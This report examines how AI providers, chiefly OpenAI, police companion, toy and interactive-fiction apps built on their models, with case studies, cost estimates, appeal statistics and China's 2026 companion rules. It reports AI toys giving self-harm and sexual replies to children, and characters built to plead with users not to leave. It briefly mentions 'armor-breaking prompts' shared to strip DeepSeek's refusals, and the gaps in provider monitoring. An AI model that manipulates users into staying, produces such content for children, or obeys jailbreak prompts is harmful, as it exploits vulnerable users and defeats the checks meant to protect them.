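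Toymakers could make this easier by naming their suppliers. Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* describes a January 2026 letter asking toymakers to disclose more about product design, data practices and safety testing. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that a plush toy for children aged three answered a question about sex with a message about self-harm, and that nobody could find out who made the toy. If it uses a commercial model, the model's provider may not know which account to close.

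### How easily a toymaker can sign up

In March 2026, PIRG published a study of what AI model providers ask developers before giving them access. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* gives the study's title as "Not for Kids. Found in Toys." OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked only for basic information, such as an email address and a credit card number, according to Landymore. Of the five providers PIRG approached, only Anthropic asked how the testers planned to use its models and whether their product was for minors.

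PIRG then built a chatbot that simulated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewritten version of an NBC News report, identifies the three as Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Anthropic's question therefore did not prevent PIRG from building the bear, but Anthropic allows products for minors if the developer adds safeguards. NBC found that Anthropic did not show its extra rules on serving minors to people who signed up as individuals instead of organisations.

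PIRG tested only the first step. It simulated a bear on a developer's screen, and a provider might still have detected a real toy once children began using it. A toymaker could also lie if a provider asked whether its product was for children. Asking would still give the provider a list of customers who admit to making products for children, which R.J. Cross, the study's lead author, said she would want if she ran an AI company. The provider could monitor those accounts more closely, and anyone who had lied would find it harder to claim ignorance of the rules. OpenAI had gone much further in 2020 and 2021, when it approved each app before launch.

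PIRG also searched for toys on sale online and found more than 20 whose sellers claimed to use OpenAI's models and five whose sellers claimed to use Google's. Some of these claims are doubtful. Some sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products and may not have been using them at all. Some claimed to use both companies' systems, which is possible, since Kumma used models from two providers.

If the claims are true, all five toys would break Google's API terms, which prohibit products aimed at under-18s. OpenAI lets developers make products for children, so the 20 or more toys would break its rules only if they lacked adequate safeguards or produced forbidden content. Google could therefore identify a violation more easily, from the packaging alone. Google did not reply to NBC's request for comment.

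Checking the toys would not cost either company much. PIRG's first four toys cost an average of about $124. At that price, 25 toys would cost about $3,100, and someone would need to spend time talking to them.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI set a minimum age of 13 for their own chatbots, while Anthropic requires users to be 18. PIRG's main objection is that these companies consider their chatbots unsuitable for young children but let other businesses put the same models into toys. A provider could reply that a developer can add filters and instructions that make a model safer than a chatbot designed for adults. In PIRG's first tests, the toy Grok refused most questions about dangerous objects and kept to its limits in long conversations, which gives that reply some support. But the reply holds only if the developer implements those safeguards properly, and FoloToy could sell Kumma without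 demonstrating that it had.

### OpenAI's guidance for apps that serve minors

OpenAI told PIRG that it already has strict policies, takes action against developers who break them, and runs classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to help prevent harm to minors. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* lists its expectations for developers, but the page is undated and may be newer than the Kumma affair.

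Organisations that serve minors must take reasonable steps to keep content safe and suitable for their users' ages. OpenAI says these steps may include:

- explaining to minors what AI tools are and how to use them responsibly
- filtering sensitive content according to the user's age
- monitoring conversations, with a way to escalate dangerous ones
- checking users' ages where the law requires it or the product makes it appropriate

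Developers must also follow child-protection and privacy laws, including the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13. PIRG found that FoloToy never asked for consent, which suggests a problem that OpenAI could have spotted by setting up one of the bears.

OpenAI recommends that developers use its newest flagship models, particularly for products aimed at minors. Kumma's default in November 2025 was GPT-4o, although GPT-5 had been available since August. If FoloToy did move the bear to a newer model, it was following this advice while OpenAI regarded the company as banned.

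The guidance lets OpenAI audit developers. Those who can't show that they comply may get a warning, and repeated or serious violations can lead to suspension or termination. OpenAI suspended FoloToy almost immediately, presumably because it considered the replies a serious violation. It has not announced an audit of any toymaker.

The classifiers are the hardest part of OpenAI's answer to assess. Kumma discussed sex with testers for up to an hour, and no filter stopped it. OpenAI may have flagged those conversations internally, but it suspended FoloToy only after PIRG had published them. Detecting the problem automatically was also difficult because the same words could be acceptable in an app for adults. If FoloToy's hidden instructions described a toy for children, a classifier could have used them to tell the difference. A provider could avoid relying on such clues by asking developers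 at signup whether minors would use their product.

OpenAI's privacy rule for young children could make later investigation harder. Before a developer processes personal data from children under 13, it must set up "zero data retention", which means OpenAI does not store what passes through the API. This protects children whose toys record their names, friends and worries, but it leaves OpenAI with no stored conversation to examine when a parent complains. A classifier can still check text as it passes through, but investigators would need recordings from the parent or logs from the toymaker, which has an interest in the outcome.

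The guidance mainly covers content, privacy and age. It has no rules limiting playing time or governing toys that present themselves as a child's best friend or plead with a child to stay. ChatGPT for Teens avoids implying that it has feelings, but OpenAI does not tell developers to apply the same restriction to robots for five-year-olds.

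## What a cut-off app can turn to in 2026

FoloToy resumed selling its bears about two weeks after OpenAI suspended the company. Its reported move to Coze is unconfirmed, but it had plenty of models to choose from. Latitude was in a much weaker position in April 2021, when the obvious fallback for its premium players was GPT-2. By late 2026, a developer that loses its provider can sign up with another in minutes and may pay less than before, although recreating its characters' personalities is harder.

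### Who would still be watching

| Replacement | Who could enforce rules | What they could see |
|---|---|---|
| Another provider's API | The new provider | All text sent to the model, under the developer's API key |
| A reseller, such as OpenRouter | The reseller and the model's provider | The reseller sees the text and the developer's account; the provider sees the text, often only under the reseller's key |
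| An open-weight model on a host's servers | The host; the model's maker only through its licence | The host can see the text; the maker sees nothing unless it is also the host |
| An open-weight model the app runs itself | The maker, through its licence; the owner of any rented hardware | The maker sees nothing; the hardware's owner knows who is renting but does not ordinarily read the text |

Switching providers helps a developer whose ban was a mistake, or one that has fixed the problem, but it does little for an app that sells explicit role-play if the new provider also prohibits that. The new provider has the same enforcement powers as the old one. A reseller makes it easier to switch between models, but the model's provider can still filter each message.

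Hosting companies give a developer more security because several of them sell the same model. Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists nine sellers of this open-weight model, including DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made it. If one closed an app's account, the developer could move its characters to another and use the same parameters. The replies might still differ slightly, since hosts can configure a model differently.

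Developers have the most control when they run the model themselves, but this one is large, with 552 billion parameters (DeepSeek, 2026). At one byte per parameter, holding it in memory would take seven graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each, and conversations would need more. The model uses only 8 billion parameters at a time to read text and 16 billion to write it, which reduces computation but not the memory needed. A smaller model, such as Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, would fit on one of those processors.

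### How far open-weight models trail

In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its capabilities index, which combines many tests, was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found a similar lag in June, when the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

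How far open-weight models lag depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag at six to seven months on cybersecurity and about seven months on a test of furniture assembly. None of these tests measures how enjoyable a character is to talk to.

Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) offer a better test for interactive fiction in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* They turned 100 film plots into games, each with a list of established facts and rules the story had to obey. One model narrated while another played a character who tried to rush or derail the plot. After every reply, an automated checker looked for contradictions, such as a character walking through a door the narrator had described as locked. A confirmed contradiction ended the game.

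GPT-5.2, a closed model, did best, but only 42% of its games were still going after 20 turns. If the risk of a contradiction were the same on every turn, one would occur about every 24 turns, and only about 1% of games would reach turn 100. The open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba did worse, as did two other closed models.

This suggests a fiction app could lose some consistency by leaving the best closed model, though newer models have since replaced most of those tested. The test was also deliberately harsh, so it is more relevant to AI Dungeon, where players do try to break the story, than to everyday conversation with a companion, where users usually don't.

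Even tests designed for role-play may miss what long-term users care about. *ArcANE* (2026) points out that most of them treat a character as a fixed identity to reproduce, so they don't show whether it changes believably as events accumulate, as a companion should over months of conversation.

In City News Service's *How China's AI Boyfriends Ran Into DeepSeek's Server Bill*, a heavy role-player in China who goes by Apple says that Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao lost track of storylines after about 200 turns, while DeepSeek kept to her setups for more than 1,000. This is one person's impression, but most of GPT-5.2's games had failed after 20 turns, a tenth of the length at which Yuanbao lost track. A developer choosing a replacement would learn more from a trial with its own users, like the one Luka ran with upvotes, than from a general ranking.

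### What 10 million messages a day would cost

The following estimate compares Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's leading models, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It assumes that:

- the app handles 10 million messages a day and generates one reply to each
- each request contains 4,000 tokens of input, covering the character's description, stored memories and recent conversation
- each reply is 100 tokens long, or about 75 words, and the model does no hidden reasoning first
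- the developer pays list prices for every token, with no discount for volume or repeated text

Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna as Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5*. DeepSeek itself charges $0.15 and $0.60 for V4.1 Flash at off-peak hours, as Yotta Labs (2026) reported, and double that at peak hours. The estimate uses the peak prices of $0.30 and $1.20, which three of the hosts on Merge's list charge all day.

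A message to Opus 5.5 then costs 1.8 cents, with 1.6 cents for input and 0.2 cents for output. The same message to V4.1 Flash costs 0.132 cents.

| Assumption changed | Opus 5.5, per day | Opus 5.5, per year | V4.1 Flash, per day | V4.1 Flash, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $180,000 | $66 million | $13,200 | $4.8 million |
| 16,000 tokens of input | $660,000 | $241 million | $49,200 | $18 million |
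| 500 tokens of reasoning before each reply | $280,000 | $102 million | $19,200 | $7 million |
| 90% of input at the discount for repeated text | $47,200 | $17 million | $2,600 | $1 million |

The row with 16,000 input tokens matches the average length of Janitor AI's requests through OpenRouter. The last row uses caching, in which the provider keeps text it has already processed and reuses it. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to reuse text, but 1.25 times the normal input price to store it for five minutes. The row assumes that the app stores the new 10% of each request and that people reply before the stored text expires. The app would save much less on someone who answers a companion once an hour.

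Some models cost more than Opus 5.5. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists both Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40, which would double the basic bill from $180,000 to $360,000 a day. Moving all of Replika's conversations to GPT-3 in 2020 would coincidentally also have cost $180,000, but each request here contains almost 14 times as much text.

The open-weight model costs less than a tenth as much as Opus 5.5 in every row, but some closed models are cheap too. For GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI charges 10 cents per million tokens of input and 50 cents per million of output. Luna would handle the basic case for $4,500 a day, less than V4.1 Flash costs even at DeepSeek's off-peak price. An app that can comply with OpenAI's rules therefore has little financial reason to leave for the open-weight model.

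Competition has helped make small closed models this cheap. GPT-6 Luna's predecessor cost $1 per million input tokens when OpenAI announced it in June, and $0.20 after a price cut in late July (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). Woolf notes that without the cut, it would have been worse value than one of DeepSeek's models.

Prices can also rise. In June 2026, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page listed output from V4 Pro, a larger DeepSeek model, at $0.87 per million tokens. By September, DeepSeek charged $1.98 off-peak and $3.96 at peak hours. A developer that moved to V4 Pro in June to save money would have seen its bill for replies more than double.

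Character.AI, the chat service that Janitor AI's founder had used, provides a rough check on the estimate. In August 2025 its chief executive said it relied more than ever on open models such as DeepSeek's and Meta's Llama, according to Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*. It spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, or about $230,000 a day, according to Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained*. Sacra's investor research report *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* says it handled over 1 billion queries a day, which would put the cost at about 0.023 cents per query. That is close to the 0.026 cents per message for V4.1 Flash in the last row, but one message may generate several queries, so the match may be partly coincidence.

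Even at that price, Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Fewer than 0.7% of Character.AI's users paid, according to City News Service. An app with so few subscribers may still lose money after switching to a cheap model.

### Rules and licences

A developer of a non-sexual companion for adults can choose fairly freely among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A developer of an erotic companion has fewer options, because only OpenAI's general policy, of the three, has no rule against consensual adult content.

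Many licences for open-weight models seem not to restrict developers. In its table of models, Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted, and Gemma 4 31B and an earlier Kimi model as "restricted use". That label covers restrictions of any kind, so a developer would need to read a restricted model's licence before using the model for an erotic companion.

Epoch AI also classes gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as unrestricted, so a developer banned from OpenAI's API could apparently still run an OpenAI model.

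A licence is also harder to enforce than a usage policy. The model's maker has no account to close and would have to learn about a violation from a journalist, a user or a group like PIRG, and then go to court or persuade the host to act. A host can enforce its own terms much more easily, since the app's messages pass through its servers.

Some restrictions are part of the model itself, which its maker has trained to refuse certain requests. Chinese users, for example, share "armor-breaking prompts" that tell DeepSeek's model to drop its moral lectures. A developer can fine-tune an open-weight model to refuse less, as Latitude did with Equinox, without needing a provider's approval.

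Governments can still intervene, whichever model an app uses. Since 15 July 2026, Chinese rules have barred AI services that offer continuous emotional interaction from providing minors with virtual partners or relatives, according to City News Service.

### DeepSeek's limits of November 2026

Users can also lose access to a character when nobody has broken a rule. Over the weekend of 15 November 2026, DeepSeek limited its free app and website because its servers were overloaded. It no longer let users continue long conversations that had been inactive for more than seven days, cut the maximum message length to about 40,000 Chinese characters, and introduced a daily quota.

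People who had built romantic partners in the app treated this as a loss. The app's rating in Xiaomi's store fell to 2.6 out of 5, and one reviewer wrote "Give me back my husband" five times in a row. Another user, who had been talking to the same character in a single conversation since January, compared the freeze to a partner suddenly developing amnesia. Programmers defended the limits, arguing that free computing power shouldn't go to long romantic stories.

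DeepSeek blamed the limits on insufficient computing power in notices in the app, but had made no separate announcement by 16 November, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek因算力不足限縮使用 長對話、每日額度雙雙受限*. unwire.hk's *傳 DeepSeek 算力告急限流 對話閒置7日不再支援 另設每日限額 易彈繁忙* (2026) cites a Reddit user who could still read old conversations and was offered the chance to export them.

V4.1 Flash processed 33.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 19–25 October, nine times as many as the week before, according to CNews' *DeepSeek не хватает мощностей. Старые диалоги отключают, суточный лимит заканчивается моментально* (2026). But unwire.hk cautions that these figures leave out DeepSeek's own app and can't prove what caused the limits.

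DeepSeek acted for capacity reasons, but it ended up limiting long conversations, which the large American providers' usage policies do not restrict. This especially affected companion users because they keep conversations going for months.

The paid API had separate rules, so developers escaped these limits, but the shortage still affected them. CNews counts eight outages since October, affecting both the chat service and the API. It gives the V4.1 Flash API's availability from August to October as 99.46%, which would mean about 47 hours offline over a year. Folha de Pernambuco's *DeepSeek limita acesso a modelo de IA por falta de capacidade* reported that in February 2025 DeepSeek had stopped developers from adding credit because it was short of capacity. They could spend the credit they already had, but an app that used it up would have lost access to the API.

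A provider can also replace the model behind an app. On 10 September 2026, DeepSeek told developers that from 14 September it would send all requests for V4 Pro to V4.1 Flash (TechNode, 2026). According to Yotta Labs, DeepSeek reversed the plan before it took effect. Had it gone ahead, an app built on V4 Pro would have had four days' notice that all its characters would change. A developer that runs an open-weight model itself can keep the old version for as long as it likes.

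That independence lasts only as long as the developer can pay for it. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational problems, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In December, the company announced that it would sell its app and business to a new company for $24.7 million in cash, subject to a judge's approval, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The buyer would also get adult users' chats, as Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) reports. A coalition of US states objected, saying that some of those chats reveal self-harm or suicidal thoughts and that the contract would not require the buyer to follow existing privacy policies.

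### What a new model doesn't reproduce

A developer can copy a character's description, stored memories and old conversations to a new model. But the model determines much of the character's manner, including its humour, the length of its replies and how readily it flirts, so the same text can produce a noticeably different companion.

Developers and users also tune their prompts to a particular model's tendencies. Besides "armor-breaking prompts", Chinese role-players share and sell rulebooks for getting DeepSeek's model to avoid romantic clichés and pace its replies like text messages. Another model would have different tendencies, so some of these instructions would be useless with it and others might make its replies worse.

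Technical settings may not carry over either. Rohrer set his characters' temperature to one to make them less predictable. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic tells developers to leave that setting out with Fable 5.2, which always reasons before it answers. V4.1 Flash also reasons by default when a developer runs it with vLLM, a program for serving language models. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* guide warns that if an app sets a low output limit, the model can use it all up on reasoning and return an empty reply. A companion app that had always used a low limit to keep messages short could end up with characters that don't answer.

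Fine-tuning is more expensive to redo because a customised version of a closed model stays on the provider's servers. The developer can reuse its training examples to fine-tune an open-weight model, but if the old provider's model generated them, a contractual ban on training competing models may apply.

Users can notice a change even when they stay on the same app. In mid-2024, a 28-year-old Character.AI user told 404 Media that her characters had been at their best in the weeks before she sensed a difference. Playtech's *Character.AI a ajuns în faliment* reports that the company later simplified the models it used for some conversations to save money, and that users noticed changes.

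When DeepSeek's quota locked Apple out, she would switch to another program connected to DeepSeek's paid API, usually with an older and cheaper model. But she said every sentence felt "like burning money", and the next day she would go back to her main conversation in the free app.

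## What the cases have in common and where they differ

OpenAI was the provider in all six cases, but its demands varied and so did the results.

| | AI Dungeon | Replika | Project December | Janitor AI | GPT Store | Kumma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2021 | 2020–2021 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024–2025 | 2025–2026 |
| Trigger | Sexual stories involving children | None known | A newspaper story and a request for more usage | Romantic and sexual chats through the site | The store's opening, then reports by journalists and researchers | A consumer group's report |
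| Rule invoked | Ban on sexual content involving minors, possibly new | None known | Use-case guidelines and safety practices | Unknown, as the letter is not public | Ban on GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship" | Ban on exploiting, endangering or sexualising minors |
| Measure taken | Demand for a filter | None known | Three conditions, then termination | Cease-and-desist letter, blocked traffic, closed user accounts | Removal of some GPTs | Suspension |
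| Time allowed | "Very short", by Latitude's account | Not applicable | Less than six weeks to agree, then about a day | Unknown | Unknown | None known |
| Alternatives | GPT-2; a stronger rival model from August | Its own model, built from GPT-2 | GPT-2 and GPT-J | New user accounts; open-source models | Other services, including apps on OpenAI's API | Mistral's model, among others |
| Outcome | Latitude complied, then changed suppliers | Luka left by choice | The site continued on weaker models | The site built its own model, and the ban lapsed | Many GPTs stayed, and OpenAI dropped the rule | Toys back on sale in about two weeks |
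| Who bore the cost | Players and Latitude | Luka | Customers with GPT-3 characters, and Rohrer | Users who lost accounts | Builders of removed GPTs | FoloToy; the effect on families is unknown |

Reporters, researchers or the developers themselves made these cases public. A developer that received a warning, removed an explicit feature and kept its account would have had little reason to tell anyone. If this happened often, the six cases make OpenAI look less effective at enforcement than it was. They are also poor evidence about Anthropic and Google, which may have dealt with similar apps without attracting attention.

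Nobody can calculate a rate of enforcement from these cases, because there appear to be no public figures for how many companion and interactive-fiction apps use a provider's API or how many of them the provider has warned, suspended or terminated. Much of the detail also comes from the app makers, because OpenAI has explained little. The main sources for its demands are Latitude, Project December's creator Jason Rohrer, and Janitor AI's founder Jan Zoltkowski.

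### When OpenAI got its way

Latitude clearly changed AI Dungeon to keep OpenAI's model. FoloToy also changed its teddy bear, though perhaps because of the bad publicity. The table below compares four conditions that might explain why some developers complied. It leaves out Replika because there is no sign that OpenAI demanded anything of its developer, Luka.

| | Relied on OpenAI alone | Much worse fallback | Single account to close | Publicity before OpenAI acted | App changed as OpenAI wanted |
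|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dungeon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Project December | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Janitor AI | Largely | Probably | No | None known | No |
| GPT Store | Yes | No | No | For some removals | In part |
| Kumma | No | No | Yes | Yes | Apparently |

Dependence on one supplier, as an explanation for why apps gave way, fits AI Dungeon best. Latitude says OpenAI was its "exclusive provider" at the time and that its game no longer depends on any single company. Rohrer already had other models connected and could refuse OpenAI's conditions without closing his site. But many of Janitor AI's users relied on OpenAI in the summer of 2023, and the site still didn't give way. Custom GPTs run only inside ChatGPT, yet romantic ones stayed up for months because OpenAI failed to find them or didn't look hard enough.

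When an app uses models from several providers, each provider's rules may cover only part of the app. By 2023, AI Dungeon's players could set the game to Safe, Moderate or Mature. According to Latitude's *Playing AI Dungeon*, ChatGPT worked only at the Safe and Moderate levels, but players who confirmed they were adults could use other models at the Mature level. OpenAI's rules were presumably the reason for ChatGPT's restriction. A player who wanted a more violent story could switch models within the game.

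The quality of the next-best model determines how much a developer loses, but it does not reliably predict what the developer will do. Latitude and Rohrer both faced the loss of GPT-3 in 2021 without an equally good replacement, but Latitude complied and Rohrer refused. Luka trained a much smaller model to write the kind of short reply that Replika's users liked. The relevant difference in quality is therefore the one an app's users notice, which may be small even when one model is far more capable than the other. Kumma fits this explanation better because a bear that chats with children doesn't need the best model on the market, and FoloToy had several to choose from.

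A provider can quickly cut off an app that reaches its model through a single account. OpenAI gave Rohrer about a day's notice and suspended FoloToy about a day after the consumer group PIRG published its report. It had no equivalent way to stop Janitor AI, whose users could open new accounts. Even with a single account, a provider may not know whether the app has lost access. After its suspension, for example, FoloToy claimed to offer OpenAI's models. In the GPT Store, OpenAI could delete any product but first had to find it among millions.

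Publicity explains when OpenAI acted better than it explains how developers responded. OpenAI acted against Project December within weeks of the San Francisco Chronicle's story, and against FoloToy almost immediately after the publicity about its toys. But by its own account, OpenAI found AI Dungeon's forbidden stories through monitoring, before the press wrote about them. It also sent its letter to Janitor AI two months before Semafor's article on the site. Publicity can also influence a developer directly. FoloToy needed to regain parents' trust in its toys whether or not OpenAI restored its access.

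AI Dungeon and Project December are the most useful cases to compare because they involved the same provider, model and year. Latitude's business depended on GPT-3 and Rohrer's side project did not, which suggests that developers complied when they needed to keep access. But the demands also differed. OpenAI asked Latitude to block material that Latitude already wanted to ban. It asked Rohrer to give up custom characters, which were central to his site, and to monitor conversations he believed should be private. NDTV described his choice as diluting the project or shutting it down. Latitude might have resisted a demand like that for longer, even with no other supplier.

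### What OpenAI policed

OpenAI's known demands and penalties concerned sexual content, minors, custom characters that people could misuse, and the monitoring of conversations. There is no public record of OpenAI objecting to an app's subscriptions, its rewards for daily use, its reminders to come back, or a character that begged a user to stay.

Two of OpenAI's rules could have prevented some people from becoming dependent on a character. One was its refusal of open-ended chatbots, for which an answer on its forum gave people "becoming attached" as one reason. The other banned romantic companions from the GPT Store, even if they avoided sex. But both rules restricted types of product, not the methods a product used to hold people's attention. For example, a builder could have complied with the romance ban by turning a girlfriend into a best friend who was just as reluctant to say goodbye.

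OpenAI acted against two products that did relatively little to keep people talking, Project December and Kumma. There is no sign that it acted over Miko 3 or Grok, toys that sometimes discouraged testers from leaving and may also have used its models. A provider would reasonably treat published evidence that Kumma discussed sexual fetishes as more urgent than a robot that acts sad when a child wants to leave, so OpenAI's apparent inaction doesn't mean it approved of what the other toys did.

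Dependence is also harder to detect than explicit text. Someone who sends a companion 100 messages a day might be neglecting their friends, or might be housebound with few friends. The provider sees the messages but knows little about the rest of the person's life.

Providers could detect some engagement-driven design, though. For example, a developer's hidden instructions might tell a character to sound hurt whenever the user tries to leave. The app sends those instructions to the provider with every message, so software could search for them. Finding them would probably be easier than judging whether a love scene is acceptable. The difficulty of measuring dependence therefore doesn't explain why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have no specific rule against discouraging users from leaving. OpenAI and Anthropic could apply their manipulation rules to such instructions, but neither is known to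 have done so against a companion app.

### Whether a cut-off only moves the problem

A common-sense objection to cutting off an app is that its developer will switch to a less supervised model, leaving its users no safer. The Janitor AI case supports it. OpenAI's letter prompted Zoltkowski to build his own model, which OpenAI could neither monitor nor restrict. Janitor AI continued to grow, and Project December also kept running after it lost access to GPT-3.

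A cut-off can still delay the harmful use and make it harder. Janitor AI's own model was available by May 2024, ten months after the letter. Until then, people who wanted OpenAI's model needed an account that OpenAI might close, and some of them probably gave up. The threat of a cut-off may also have persuaded other developers to drop an idea or add safeguards, although no one has measured this.

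The argument about cost and delay was much stronger in April 2021, when Latitude had no comparable model to switch to. Developers can now switch providers in minutes, so a ban is unlikely to keep a determined company out of the market for long.

Another reply is that a provider can limit its own part in the harm even if it can't prevent it. The rerouting arrangement of August 2021 limited OpenAI's part by keeping flagged AI Dungeon requests away from its model. This aim is modest but reasonable for a company that sells the text, since the existence of other sellers doesn't make it less responsible for its own sales.

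A provider can limit its involvement in a product only if it knows that the product uses its model. OpenAI could not tell whether Alilo's toy bunny used its model, and it had no account in Alilo's name to close.

An app that moves doesn't always adopt worse rules, though the objection assumes it will. Latitude kept AI Dungeon's ban on sexual content involving children when it changed suppliers, because it agreed with the ban. Less supervision can also protect privacy, since a developer that runs its own model doesn't have to send intimate conversations to another company.

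Overall, the cases support the displacement objection when a provider aims to protect an app's existing users, because those users can follow the app to its next model, where the provider has no control over what happens to them. The objection is much weaker when the provider aims to stop its own model from writing something, because cutting off the app can achieve that even if the app survives.

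### Mistakes and appeals

Providers also do harm when they suspend an account by mistake. In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts belonging to Belo, a Latin American financial app for transfers, currency exchange and prepaid cards. The case differs from a companion app losing the model behind its characters, because Belo's employees used the accounts for their own work. But it is a well-documented example of a provider suspending a whole organisation and reversing the decision within a day.

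Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, posted about the suspension on 17 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). Mint gives 18 April, perhaps because of the time difference with India. In the notice that Financial Express reproduced, Anthropic attributed the suspension to "a high volume of signals" of policy violations, but did not identify the policy or describe what anyone at Belo had done. Anthropic offered Molina an online form for his appeal.

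Molina complained publicly, and Anthropic restored the accounts more than 15 hours later. According to Mint, Anthropic wrote that it had investigated the appeal and apologised for the inconvenience. The term "false positive" is Molina's, and he qualified it with "apparently". The apology and the restored access support his description, but they don't show what Anthropic's software had detected. One employee might have broken a rule, for example, in which case Anthropic's mistake was to suspend everyone else.

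Anthropic had also written that its team reviewed the signals before it revoked access. If so, human review failed to prevent the mistake. Reviewers who see only the passages that software has flagged may lack the context to disagree with the software, and reviewers with thousands of cases may not have time to look for more context.

Tom's Hardware pointed out that it is unclear whether the appeal or the publicity got the accounts back. Other people made unverified claims online that they had submitted the same form and waited months, which would give a small developer without an audience good reason to worry. The wait matters more for a companion app than it did for Belo, because the app's subscribers would be waiting too, probably without knowing why their characters had stopped replying.

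Belo already had access to Google's Gemini, which protected it from a complete shutdown. Molina said that switching would still mean losing conversation histories and the processes the company had built around Claude, which he considered inconvenient but not critical.

Anthropic's published totals give some idea of how often appeals succeed:

| | July–December 2024 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
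| Banned accounts | 1.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,500 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 4.2% | 10.6% |

The earlier figures come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), and the percentages are calculated from the totals. Bans increased about tenfold between the two periods, and the share of appeals that succeeded more than doubled. A larger share of the bans may have been mistakes as Anthropic banned more accounts, or Anthropic may have become more willing to correct its mistakes.

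The 42,000 reversals in 2026 equal about 0.4% of that period's bans, but this is not Anthropic's error rate, because there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans and some innocent people may have gone to a competitor instead. Applying the 10.6% success rate of appeals to every ban would give 1.2 million mistakes, which is probably far too high because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. Anthropic doesn't divide the totals by type of customer, so they don't show how often it wrongly bans developers in general or developers of companion apps in particular.

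There is no public record of any developer in the six cases winning an appeal against OpenAI. The builder who lost a popular GPT complained, as Molina did, that the provider would not explain what was wrong. Providers have some reason to be vague, since a detailed explanation could teach a dishonest developer how to avoid detection. But a provider could name the rule and the approximate date of the violation, which would give an honest developer something to investigate without revealing how the provider's software works.

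### What a state can reach

A provider can enforce its usage policy only while an app uses its model. A government can regulate an app whichever model it uses, as Italy did with Replika, but it has little power over companies abroad. China has gone much further with its Interim Measures on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, which cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to offer continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, study aids and work assistants are exempt if they don't offer such interaction.

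The Chinese rules deal directly with engagement-driven design. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists these duties among others:

- Companies must not induce emotional dependence or design a service to replace real social contact.
- They must let people leave easily and must not use further conversation to delay them.
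- They must remind people who show signs of dependence that they are talking to an AI, and display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.
- They must tell users in advance before closing a service, if possible.

Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* interprets the two-hour reminder as applying to everyone, not only to users who seem dependent. Under either interpretation, the rules cover conduct that OpenAI is not known to have penalised. A companion robot that reacted to a goodbye as Miko 3 did would probably break the rule on leaving.

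China can also act at several points. A company must submit a safety assessment before it launches such a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Before app stores list the app, they must check that the company has done this. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. For a large technology company, an order to stop the service or its removal from app stores would be much more serious.

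The largest companies responded by shutting down features. Tencent's Yuanbao ended its custom characters on 30 June, and Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao followed on 15 July, after about ten days' notice. The rules do not prohibit companions for adults, but according to Just Security, they leave the meaning of "sustained emotional interaction" unclear, and the companies decided it was safest to remove characters built for companionship. Latitude responded similarly to OpenAI in 2021, when it rushed out a crude filter that blocked far more than the forbidden stories.

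People who lost their characters described both the benefits and the dangers of these relationships. In Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), a 24-year-old student named Li, who had talked to her Doubao character for more than five hours a day, said it had helped her out of a spiral of self-doubt. Another user, Chen, had exchanged over 35,000 messages with a character based on her former boyfriend and found that it had made her cling to the past, the kind of dependence the rules are meant to prevent. After the shutdown, she moved the character to another ByteDance app and paid for a similar one elsewhere, but neither felt the same.

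Chen's search for a replacement shows that displacement can also happen under a state's rules. Other users tried to recreate their partners by uploading old chats to different apps, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). Smaller companion apps kept running, and ByteDance itself directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, an app for chatting with artificial characters. The Straits Times' *‘Like my lover’* reported that Doubao would let people view and export their characters' data until mid-October, which gave them much longer to prepare than Rohrer's customers had.

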